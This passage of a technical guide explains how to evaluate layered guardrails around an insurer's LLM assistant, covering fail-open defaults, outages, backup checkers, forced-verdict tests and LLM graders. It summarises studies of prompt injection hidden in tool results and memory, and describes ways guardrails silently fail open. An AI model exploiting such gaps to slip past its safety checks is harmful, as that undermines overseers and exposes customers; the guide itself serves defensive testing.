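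Other gaps depend on the type of request or on a setting. API7, which makes a gateway between applications and LLMs, notes that its guardrails don't screen file uploads or downloads, even when the gateway is set to fail closed. NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* describes a configuration called `default` that passes every request straight to the model. It is meant for development, but its name could easily mislead someone setting up a live service.

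Safeguards can also differ between a company's own chatbot and its developer interface. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one of three answers about voting. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the testers had done some of their testing through its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with those from the website and found them comparable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before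 Midterms*).

If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards don't explain the errors. The comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. But the public chatbot and the developer interface have differed before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* recounts that in 2024 Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer interface later. An insurer that builds on a developer interface shouldn't assume it gets every protection the public chatbot has.

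Updates to a hosted checker are harder to notice, because the rail keeps running. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a February 2026 change to language detection and a March change to the harm filters that was meant to improve accuracy and reduce false positives. Even an improvement can make a threshold that the insurer tuned on the old version unsuitable for the new one.

### What the software does by default

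Several products fail open unless the developer changes a setting. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform skips screening and continues, which can expose unscreened answers, if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Promptfoo points out that an answer without a block signal may therefore not have been screened. Google's project-wide setting also defaults to inspecting answers without blocking them, so a customer can still receive an answer that was logged as a violation.

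OpenAI's Guardrails library calls its default mode "fail-safe", but this mode fails open. OpenAI's *Quickstart* explains that a check that can't run, for example because the model name is invalid, returns `tripwire_triggered=False`. A check that runs and finds nothing wrong returns the same value, so a typo could disable a rail for months unnoticed. The alternative mode, "fail-secure", raises an exception instead. A similar library, described in Mend's *Error handling*, also continues by default, but it marks the result with `execution_failed=True`, which can be used to trigger an alarm.

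Other products fail closed, at least in part. LiteLLM, another gateway, by default blocks a request if Model Armor returns an error while scanning an attachment. A company could therefore use the same Google service through one route that fails open and another that fails closed. LiteLLM also blocks attachments that are too large to scan, so users can't avoid the check by sending a bigger file. Arcjet, a security vendor, lets direct checks of text fail open but refuses an agent's tool calls if it can't evaluate them. This seems sensible, since a tool call might pay out money. Since version 0.24, the output rails in one of NVIDIA's engines fail closed on streamed answers if a check breaks.

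### One rail down for an hour

Which choice is better depends on how many violations the missing rail would have stopped and whether another rail can stop them instead. If the system failed open for a whole day without the content-safety rail, the topic-control rail would reduce the number of harmful answers reaching users from 200 to 60. The topic-control rail lets through harmful answers that are on topic. In the earlier breakdown, half of the harmful answers that passed it were advice on false claims.

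Unsupported answers have no such backup, so a day without the fact-checking rail could let through all 600.

Most outages are shorter, so the table covers one hour, in which the assistant gives about 4,170 answers. The third column counts only acceptable answers that the two working rails would have passed.

| Rail down for an hour (invented figures) | Violations of its type released by failing open | Acceptable answers withheld by failing closed | Acceptable answers withheld per violation stopped |
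|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 2.5 | 3,920 | 1,570 |
| Fact-checking | 25 | 4,020 | 160 |
| Topic control | 8 | 3,980 | 480 |

In this example, the content-safety rail has the weakest case for failing closed on numbers alone, although many developers would choose it first. Failing closed makes sense only if one harmful answer is worse than about 1,570 refusals. Whether it is depends on the kind of harm. Without the overlap, the threshold would be about 470 refusals.

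On these numbers, the case is strongest for the fact-checking rail. A wrong hotel limit usually does less damage than dangerous medical advice, but there are ten times as many unsupported answers to stop.

### Short failures through the day

Rails also fail for a moment at a time. Suppose each of the three is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently. The share of answers that meet at least one missing check is:

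1 − 0.995^3 = 1.49%

That is about 1,490 answers a day. Failing closed withholds all of them, including about 1,480 acceptable ones, which raises the total number of acceptable answers withheld by about a quarter. Failing open releases each answer unless a working rail blocks it.

Failing open does little damage here. Each rail is unavailable for about 500 answers a day, and 500 typical answers include one harmful, three unsupported and one off topic. The topic-control rail stops most of the harmful ones, so about four violations a day get through, compared with about 156 a day that the stack misses even when every rail is working.

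The same 99.5% could mean a single outage of 3.6 hours each month. The monthly total of unsupported answers would be similar, but about 90 of them would reach customers in one afternoon, perhaps during a strike that caused a surge in questions and the overload.

The three rails are also unlikely to fail independently if they share a server. They would then fail together, and only about 500 answers a day would miss at least one check, instead of 1,490. But those 500 would have no check at all, so the topic-control rail couldn't catch an unsafe answer while the content-safety rail was down. With shared hosting, failing closed therefore blocks fewer answers, but failing open is more dangerous.

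### Retries and backup checkers

The simplest remedy is to retry the check. If four out of five failures are brief enough that a second attempt succeeds, the number of answers missing a check falls from 1,490 a day to about 300.

Each retry needs a time limit. The insurer's fact check usually takes 350 milliseconds, so the application could stop waiting after 700 and retry once with the same limit. No customer would then wait more than 1.4 seconds for this check. A much shorter limit would discard verdicts that were only slow. These would probably be the verdicts that matter most, since long answers tend to take longest to check and contain the most claims that could be wrong.

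Retrying makes an overload worse, so an application should pause or use another checker when NVIDIA's server rejects a request with its specific overload response.

That other checker can be much simpler than the main one. If the insurer adds a backup that is also available 99.5% of the time and fails independently, both checkers will be down for only 0.0025% of answers, or two or three a day instead of 500. This works only if the backup runs on separate hosting, and preferably under a separate account, so that one expired key can't stop both.

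For the content-safety rail, the backup could be a small guard model with a fixed list of harms. Suppose it catches 70% of harmful answers, independently of the topic-control rail, and wrongly blocks 3% of acceptable ones. During an hour's outage, fewer than one harmful answer would get through instead of 2.5. The backup would wrongly block about 120 good answers, while failing closed would withhold 3,920. The backup can be useful even if it misses the same kinds of harmful answers as the main checker, because it only has to replace that checker during the outage.

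A backup for the fact-checking rail could be a prompted self-check on another company's LLM, or ordinary code that compares amounts and deadlines with a table of policy limits. The code is fast and costs little to run, but it can't detect an exclusion the LLM made up. Either way, the insurer has another threshold to tune and has to pay for another service that is mostly idle.

### Withholding an answer can also do harm

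Google built its integration for high availability, which is a legitimate reason to fail open, since people need answers to their questions. In Gardner's election study, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The study doesn't show how many people missed a deadline because of this, and a voter may be better off with no date than with a wrong one. But an error rate based only on the answers people received would leave out the voters who didn't get one.

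The harm from not answering depends on the application. If a talking teddy bear like Kumma loses its harm check, it can stop talking, and no child is worse off. But a customer stranded at an airport at midnight may have no one else to ask. The insurer can't send everyone to its staff either, because an outage would send them more than 4,000 extra conversations an hour.

A reduced mode is often the best compromise. While a rail is down, the assistant stops writing its own answers and returns only text that people have approved in advance. For the hotel question, it could show the travel delay clause and the exclusions page, with the policy name at the top so the customer can see whether it is hers. It could also give set answers to the most common questions and always show the emergency assistance number.

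This mode generates no new text, so there is none to check for harm or factual errors. It can still return the wrong clause if retrieval fails, and customers have to interpret the insurance wording themselves. Someone also has to keep the approved answers up to date. Old scripts can seem strange when software suddenly starts using them, as happened with Woolworths' assistant.

### A policy for each rail

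The insurer doesn't have to treat all its rails alike. After one retry and an attempt with the backup, it could do the following:

| Missing rail | What the application does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Switches to the reduced mode | Customers lose personal answers, nearly all of which would have been fine |
| Fact-checking | Shows the clauses for questions about cover, and answers greetings as usual | Customers have to interpret the wording |
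| Topic control | Sends the answer, if the content-safety rail has passed it | Some restaurant tips get through |
| All three | Switches to the reduced mode | No new answers |

The topic-control rail can reasonably fail open while the content-safety rail can still stop medical advice, but not if both are down.

An application that fails open can also store the answers it sent unchecked and run the missing check once the rail is working again. If the fact-checking rail then finds a wrong hotel limit, the insurer can write to the customer, perhaps before she books. The insurer needs her contact details and someone to review the flags, because most will be false alarms.

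### Alarms for missing verdicts

For each answer, the application should record "pass", "block" or "no verdict" for every rail. With 100,000 answers a day and three rails, the insurer should find 300,000 records a day. If a result is missing, the application should write "no verdict" itself instead of relying on the failed rail to report it. NVIDIA's server used to return a pass if the requested rails couldn't run on a message, but it now returns an error code.

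At 99.5% availability, each rail would fail to give a verdict about 21 times an hour, so an alarm on every failure would soon annoy the staff. An alarm set at 100 failures an hour would detect a real outage within minutes, because a rail that is completely down misses about 70 answers a minute.

Failures that look like passes need a different alarm that goes off when the blocks stop. The content-safety rail normally blocks 675 answers a day, or about 28 an hour. If traffic is steady and blocks occur independently, the chance that a block is followed by ten minutes without another is about 0.9%, so an alarm with a ten-minute limit would go off by chance about six times a day. The chance that a block is followed by 30 minutes without another is less than one in a million. The insurer would need a longer limit at night, when fewer customers write.

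A gap in one part of the service may barely change the total. If the insurer launches a phone app that accounts for 5% of answers and forgets to connect it to the content-safety rail, that rail's blocks fall only from 28 an hour to about 27. The insurer should count verdicts separately for the website, the app and every other route to the customer.

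## Testing the whole stack before and after launch

Alarms can reveal that a rail has gone quiet, but it takes a test with known answers to show how many violations the stack catches when every rail is running. The insurer can test its stack in this order:

1. Collect labelled answers for each type of violation, plus acceptable and borderline ones.
2. Run each rail alone on all of them.
3. Run the complete application.
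4. Remove one rail at a time.
5. Force each rail to return "allow", then "block".
6. Make each rail time out or return an unreadable reply.
7. In every run, record which rails objected to each answer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written for developers of the most capable models, also covers testing safeguards individually and all together. It recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence, which makes sense for an insurer whose own staff chose the rails.

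### Collecting the test answers

Each case needs the customer's question, the retrieved passages, a draft answer, its correct label and the action the application should take.

| Test set (invented sizes) | Number | Where the insurer can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | Past misses, and drafts that a claims investigator bases on real fraud cases |
| Unsupported | 300 | Correct answers with one amount, deadline or condition changed |
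| Off topic | 300 | Real conversations that drifted |
| Acceptable | 3,000 | A random sample of real answers |
| Borderline | 200 | Answers on which two labellers disagree |

The acceptable set is large because false-block rates are small. With 3,000 answers, a measured rate of 0.5% is accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. About 99% of real answers are acceptable, so the labellers can run the stack first and read only the 190 or so answers it blocks. Borderline answers need a separate score, because blocking one is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

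Each test should reuse saved drafts instead of generating new ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 700 identical prompts a second time, with settings that should have reproduced the same text, and 6.3% of the responses differed. Two rails tested on fresh answers would therefore receive slightly different text. A well-trained assistant would also refuse most harmful questions, leaving the content-safety rail little to catch.

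Near-copies make a test set look bigger than it is. Forty rewordings of one question about a stolen camera test a rail little more thoroughly than a handful would. When the insurer splits the answers into one half for choosing thresholds and another for the final test, it should keep near-copies in the same half. Otherwise the final test partly repeats the answers used for tuning.

### Each rail alone, and the overlap between two

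Every rail should judge every set, including violations it isn't meant to catch. The application must also wait for all the verdicts during the test, even if it normally stops at the first rejection. The insurer can then count how often two rails miss the same answers:

| Harmful answers (invented figures) | Topic-control rail misses | Topic-control rail catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety rail misses | 14 | 6 | 20 |
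| Content-safety rail catches | 46 | 134 | 180 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

If the two rails made errors independently, they would both miss 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 answers on average. They both missed 14, which would happen by chance in fewer than one test in a thousand. In the joint-miss formula, this is a correlation of about 0.29.

The overlap is clearly real, but its size is uncertain. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a share p of n cases is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

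(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Both rails missed 14 of the 200 harmful answers, which gives an interval of roughly 4% to 11% for the combined miss rate. At 200 harmful answers a day, anywhere from 8 to 23 could get past both rails. The topic-control rail's value as a backup is even less certain, because it depends on the 20 answers that the content-safety rail missed. The topic-control rail caught 6 of them, or 30%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. To narrow that interval to between 22% and 40%, the insurer would need about 100 misses by the content-safety rail, and finding that many would take about 1,000 harmful answers.

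A rail can also get a perfect test score and still miss violations. One that misses 1% of violations has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test set (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). As a rule of thumb, no misses in n cases rules out only miss rates above about 3/n. The insurer would need about 3,000 cases without a miss to show that the true rate is below 0.1%.

More answers of the same kind would narrow these intervals, but they wouldn't make the test set any more like real traffic.

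### The complete application

The next test sends questions through the real application and checks the final answers that customers see. It can find faults that tests on saved drafts can't, such as a fact check that nobody switched on or a redrafted answer that skips the rails.

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) review guardrails against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. They distinguish the share of attempts that pass the guardrail from the share that end with harm reaching the user. Suppose the insurer asks 200 harmful questions, the assistant refuses 150, and the content-safety rail misses 5 of the 50 harmful drafts. The rail's miss rate is 10%, but only 2.5% of the questions end in harm. If the insurer later switches to a model that refuses less often, the second figure will rise even though the rail hasn't changed.

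Wang and colleagues also recommend measuring security, delay and false positives together. The insurer should therefore send the acceptable questions through the complete application too, especially because Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stack refused more harmless prompts than expected from tests of its parts.

The results need a separate line for each type of violation, because a high overall rate can hide the failure of one rail. Suppose 850 of 1,000 test violations are harmful, 100 are off topic and 50 are unsupported, because harmful examples are the easiest to find in public collections. With the fact-checking rail switched off, the stack could still stop about 88% of all violations while stopping none of the 50 unsupported answers.

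### Removing a rail or forcing its verdict

In a simple veto stack, removing a rail releases only the answers that no other rail catches, so the overlap table predicts the result. Without the content-safety rail, 46 more harmful answers should get through, and without the topic-control rail, 6 more should. If removing the topic-control rail releases no harmful or off-topic answers, the rail probably wasn't running, or its verdicts never reached the final decision.

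Removing one rail is a poor way to measure how good it is, because the other rail still catches the 134 answers that both catch. Removal can also change how the rest of an application behaves. One that fails closed might withhold every answer when a rail is missing, which would make that rail look extremely effective.

Forcing the rail to return "allow" avoids this problem, because the rest of the application runs as usual. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, compared the two methods on BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens an AI agent's tool calls for malicious instructions. BARBICAN is a cascade whose early stages sent 7,453 of 25,000 test prompts to a neural classifier for further checking.

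| Change to the classifier | Decisions that changed, of 25,000 |
|---|---|
| Switched off, its prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
| Switched off, its prompts left without a verdict | 135 |
| Switched off, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Forced to return "malicious" | 12 |
| Forced to return "harmless" | 140 |
| Replaced with a stronger classifier | 16 |

The classifier seems to matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what "off" means. Forcing its verdict each way gives a clearer answer. The two forced runs differed on 152 prompts, so the classifier could influence only those decisions. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than a rule that always returns "malicious", and buying a better model would have been a waste of money.

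The insurer's three rails run in parallel, so forcing a rail to return "allow" should give nearly the same result as removing it. If the insurer puts a small classifier in front of its harm checker, though, it should test the harm checker with forced verdicts.

Forcing "block" is just as useful and takes only a few minutes. Every answer should then fail, and any that gets through has bypassed the rail. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a disconnected verdict in the code of SafeHarness, another defence for AI agents. SafeHarness raises a flag if either a text pattern matches or an LLM objects, but it consults the LLM only after a pattern has matched. The LLM's verdict therefore can't affect the flag, although the LLM still rewrites the text the agent receives.

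### Breaking a rail on purpose

The insurer also needs to test its plan for outages. It can make each rail exceed its time limit, return an error, leave out the verdict field, and return text that isn't a verdict. After each fault, the tester checks whether the application retried, used the backup, took the planned action for that rail and recorded "no verdict". Finally, the tester takes down all three rails at once, since they may share a server.

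Automatic checks can fail silently, just as rails can. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal-assistant system that Wu built and ran, which had 827 automatic checks. For months, 67 of them ran an empty piece of code and passed every time, because the program looked for the code in the wrong field. Wu's team found the fault when they deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed. A rail or alarm that has never failed a test may also be unable to fail, as these checks were.

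### Crediting the right safeguard

If a log records only final outcomes, the rails can get credit for attacks that the model or the provider's filter stopped. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested this on teams of AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in tool results and stored memory. With GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure platform and no defence of its own, the application resisted all 90 attacks. Azure's built-in filter stopped 54 of them, and the model resisted the other 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 90 without a provider filter.

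The first system could lose much of its protection if the company moved to another host, a risk that isn't visible from the two perfect scores. The model might resist the other 54 attacks as well, but the test couldn't show this while the filter was on.

To find out what stopped each attack, Hossain and colleagues checked every run for four outcomes in a fixed order: a successful attack, a block by the application's own defence, the provider's filter marker, and a safe response from the models. They recorded only the first match. This method is simple, but if two safeguards would have stopped an attack, it counts only one of them. The insurer should record the result of every rail and of the provider's filter, and whether the assistant itself refused.

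Hossain and colleagues also recommend at least one test without the provider's filter, where possible. If the insurer can't turn the filter off, it can send its saved harmful drafts straight to the rails. This shows what the rails catch without help from the provider or the model.

### NVIDIA's add-one-rail test

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test of a company chatbot that ran on Llama 3.1 70B and answered questions from internal documents. NVIDIA wrote or collected 215 interactions, about a tenth of them with several turns, and gave each an expected result, such as a refusal. It then added one kind of protection at a time.

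| Configuration | Violations detected | Average latency | Latency exceeded by the slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rails | 75.0% | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Content safety on input and output | 83.0% | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
| Plus topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

Turning on all the protections cut the share of undetected violations from 25% to about 1% and added half a second to the average response time. Many companies would readily accept that trade-off.

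In the first row, the chatbot without rails still "detected" three quarters of the violations. It had only its instructions and documents, so these detections must come from the model's own behaviour. The percentages therefore describe the whole chatbot, and a different model could score much higher or lower without rails.

The order of the rows also affects how much each rail seems to add. In the insurer's overlap table, when the content-safety rail comes first, it catches 180 harmful answers and the topic-control rail adds 6. In the reverse order, the topic-control rail catches 140 and the content-safety rail adds 46. NVIDIA reports only one order and doesn't test each rail alone, so the 9.8-point gain from topic control doesn't measure that rail's own catch rate.

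The test has larger gaps for someone building a stack of output rails. Topic control checked only the user's message, and there was no separate fact-checking rail, although the chatbot answered from documents. NVIDIA wrote the test and sells the guard models. NVIDIA also didn't report false blocks, so a chatbot that refused every question could have scored 100%. However, the insurer could use the evaluation tool in NVIDIA's toolkit to repeat the test with its own rails and a large set of acceptable questions.

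### When a language model grades the results

Testing the complete application produces thousands of new answers, so developers often have an LLM label them. The worst LLM for this is the guard model that runs in the rail. If it passed 20 harmful answers, it will probably label the same 20 as safe again, and the measured catch rate will be near 100%.

Using a related model as the grader can cause a milder version of this problem, as it did for Goel and colleagues' judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own provider. The grader should therefore differ from both the assistant and the guard models, and people should check a sample of its labels.

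Graders are also inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader the same text twice, it changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases. At that rate, about nine of the labels on the insurer's 200 harmful answers would change between two runs, more than the six answers that the topic-control rail adds. Alotaibi and Ahmed dealt with this by grading each distinct answer five times, taking the majority verdict and reusing it wherever the same text appeared. Grading an answer repeatedly doesn't correct a consistent mistake, though. On 80 answers where all five verdicts agreed, a human labeller agreed with the grader on only 63.

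The grader sometimes refuses to grade harmful text. It refused to grade 240 of about 8,000 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of those 240 to be successful attacks. A script that counts a refusal as "no violation" would miss these attacks and make the stack look safer than it is. Responses that the grader refuses to grade should go to another grader or a person.

If people have labelled enough answers to measure the grader's own error rates, a formula can correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a version of this one:

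true violation rate = (share flagged + share of acceptable answers cleared − 1) / (share of acceptable answers cleared + share of violations flagged − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 90% of violations and clears 95% of acceptable answers. If it flags 8% of the answers in a test, the corrected violation rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 3.5%. The confidence interval must also account for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. For one fairly noisy grader, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labelled answers to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many answers the grader labelled.

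The correction doesn't help much on live traffic. Only about 0.17% of the answers that pass the insurer's stack are violations, but this grader would flag more than 5% of those answers. If its false-flag rate were 4.8% instead of 5%, the estimate would be off by more than the true violation rate.

The error rates may also change with the assistant's model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well LLM judges separated right from wrong answers to biology questions, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). One judge scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In another case, applying the same correction for judge errors to two models ranked the worse one higher, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct ranking. After changing the assistant's model, the insurer should label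 a new sample before trusting the grader.

### Monitoring after launch

The simplest live test is to send known cases through the running system. A protected test mode replaces the assistant's draft with a saved one, which the application processes like any other answer but doesn't show to a customer. If the insurer sends one harmful, one unsupported, one off-topic and one acceptable draft through both its website and its phone app every ten minutes, it runs 1,152 cases a day, or about 1% of traffic. This would quickly reveal an app that nobody had connected to the content-safety rail.

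These drafts should be easy ones that the rail has always judged correctly, so that a single wrong verdict is worth investigating. Harder cases belong in a weekly test. The alarm also has to work when the application fails. Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, one of them because a quiet-hours filter had also silenced the emergency channel.

The content-safety rail's daily block count is much better at revealing extra false blocks than extra misses, because most of its blocks are false. The rail normally blocks 675 answers a day, and if traffic is steady, the count should stay between about 600 and 750 on nearly every day. If an update raised the false-block rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, the count would jump to about 870. If the catch rate instead fell from 90% to 80%, the count would drop only to 655, which is within the normal range.

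User appeals also reveal false blocks more readily than wrong answers that reach customers. A button for appealing refusals would soon give the insurer plenty of examples of false blocks, but a person has to review the appeals because people seeking help with fraud can press it too. A customer who is told the wrong hotel limit has no reason to object until the insurer rejects part of her claim weeks later. Claims staff should therefore be able to look up what the assistant told her and report the error.

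Someone should also regularly read ordinary answers. In Wu's study of 22 incidents, people reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures. The study covers one system and leaves out faults that the system's automatic tests caught before launch, so the share may not apply elsewhere. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading output as a user would, and still finds more problems this way than through the automatic checks.

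Any change to the application calls for a new test, but not always the whole sequence:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The assistant's model or instructions | The complete application with newly generated answers, and the grader |
| A guard model or threshold | That rail on the saved answers, its overlap with the others, and false blocks |
| The harm list or topic policy | The labels the change affects, then that rail |
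| The policy wordings | The labels of the fact-checking set, then retrieval and the fact-checking rail |
| The toolkit, the hosting or a route to the customer | Forced verdicts, timeouts and planted cases |

People often forget to update the test labels when a policy changes. If the hotel limit drops from €150 to €100 in June, a test answer that was correct in May becomes wrong. If it is still labelled correct, a fact-checking rail that blocks it will appear to have got worse.

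When two versions judge the same answers, only the answers on which they differ show which is better. In Hossain and colleagues' test of direct attacks on GPT-5, adding ChannelGuard cut the number of successful attacks from 10 to 5 out of 30. It stopped six attacks that had succeeded before, but one that had failed before now succeeded. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. An insurer that saw the same result after changing a guard model would need more test cases before deciding which version to keep.
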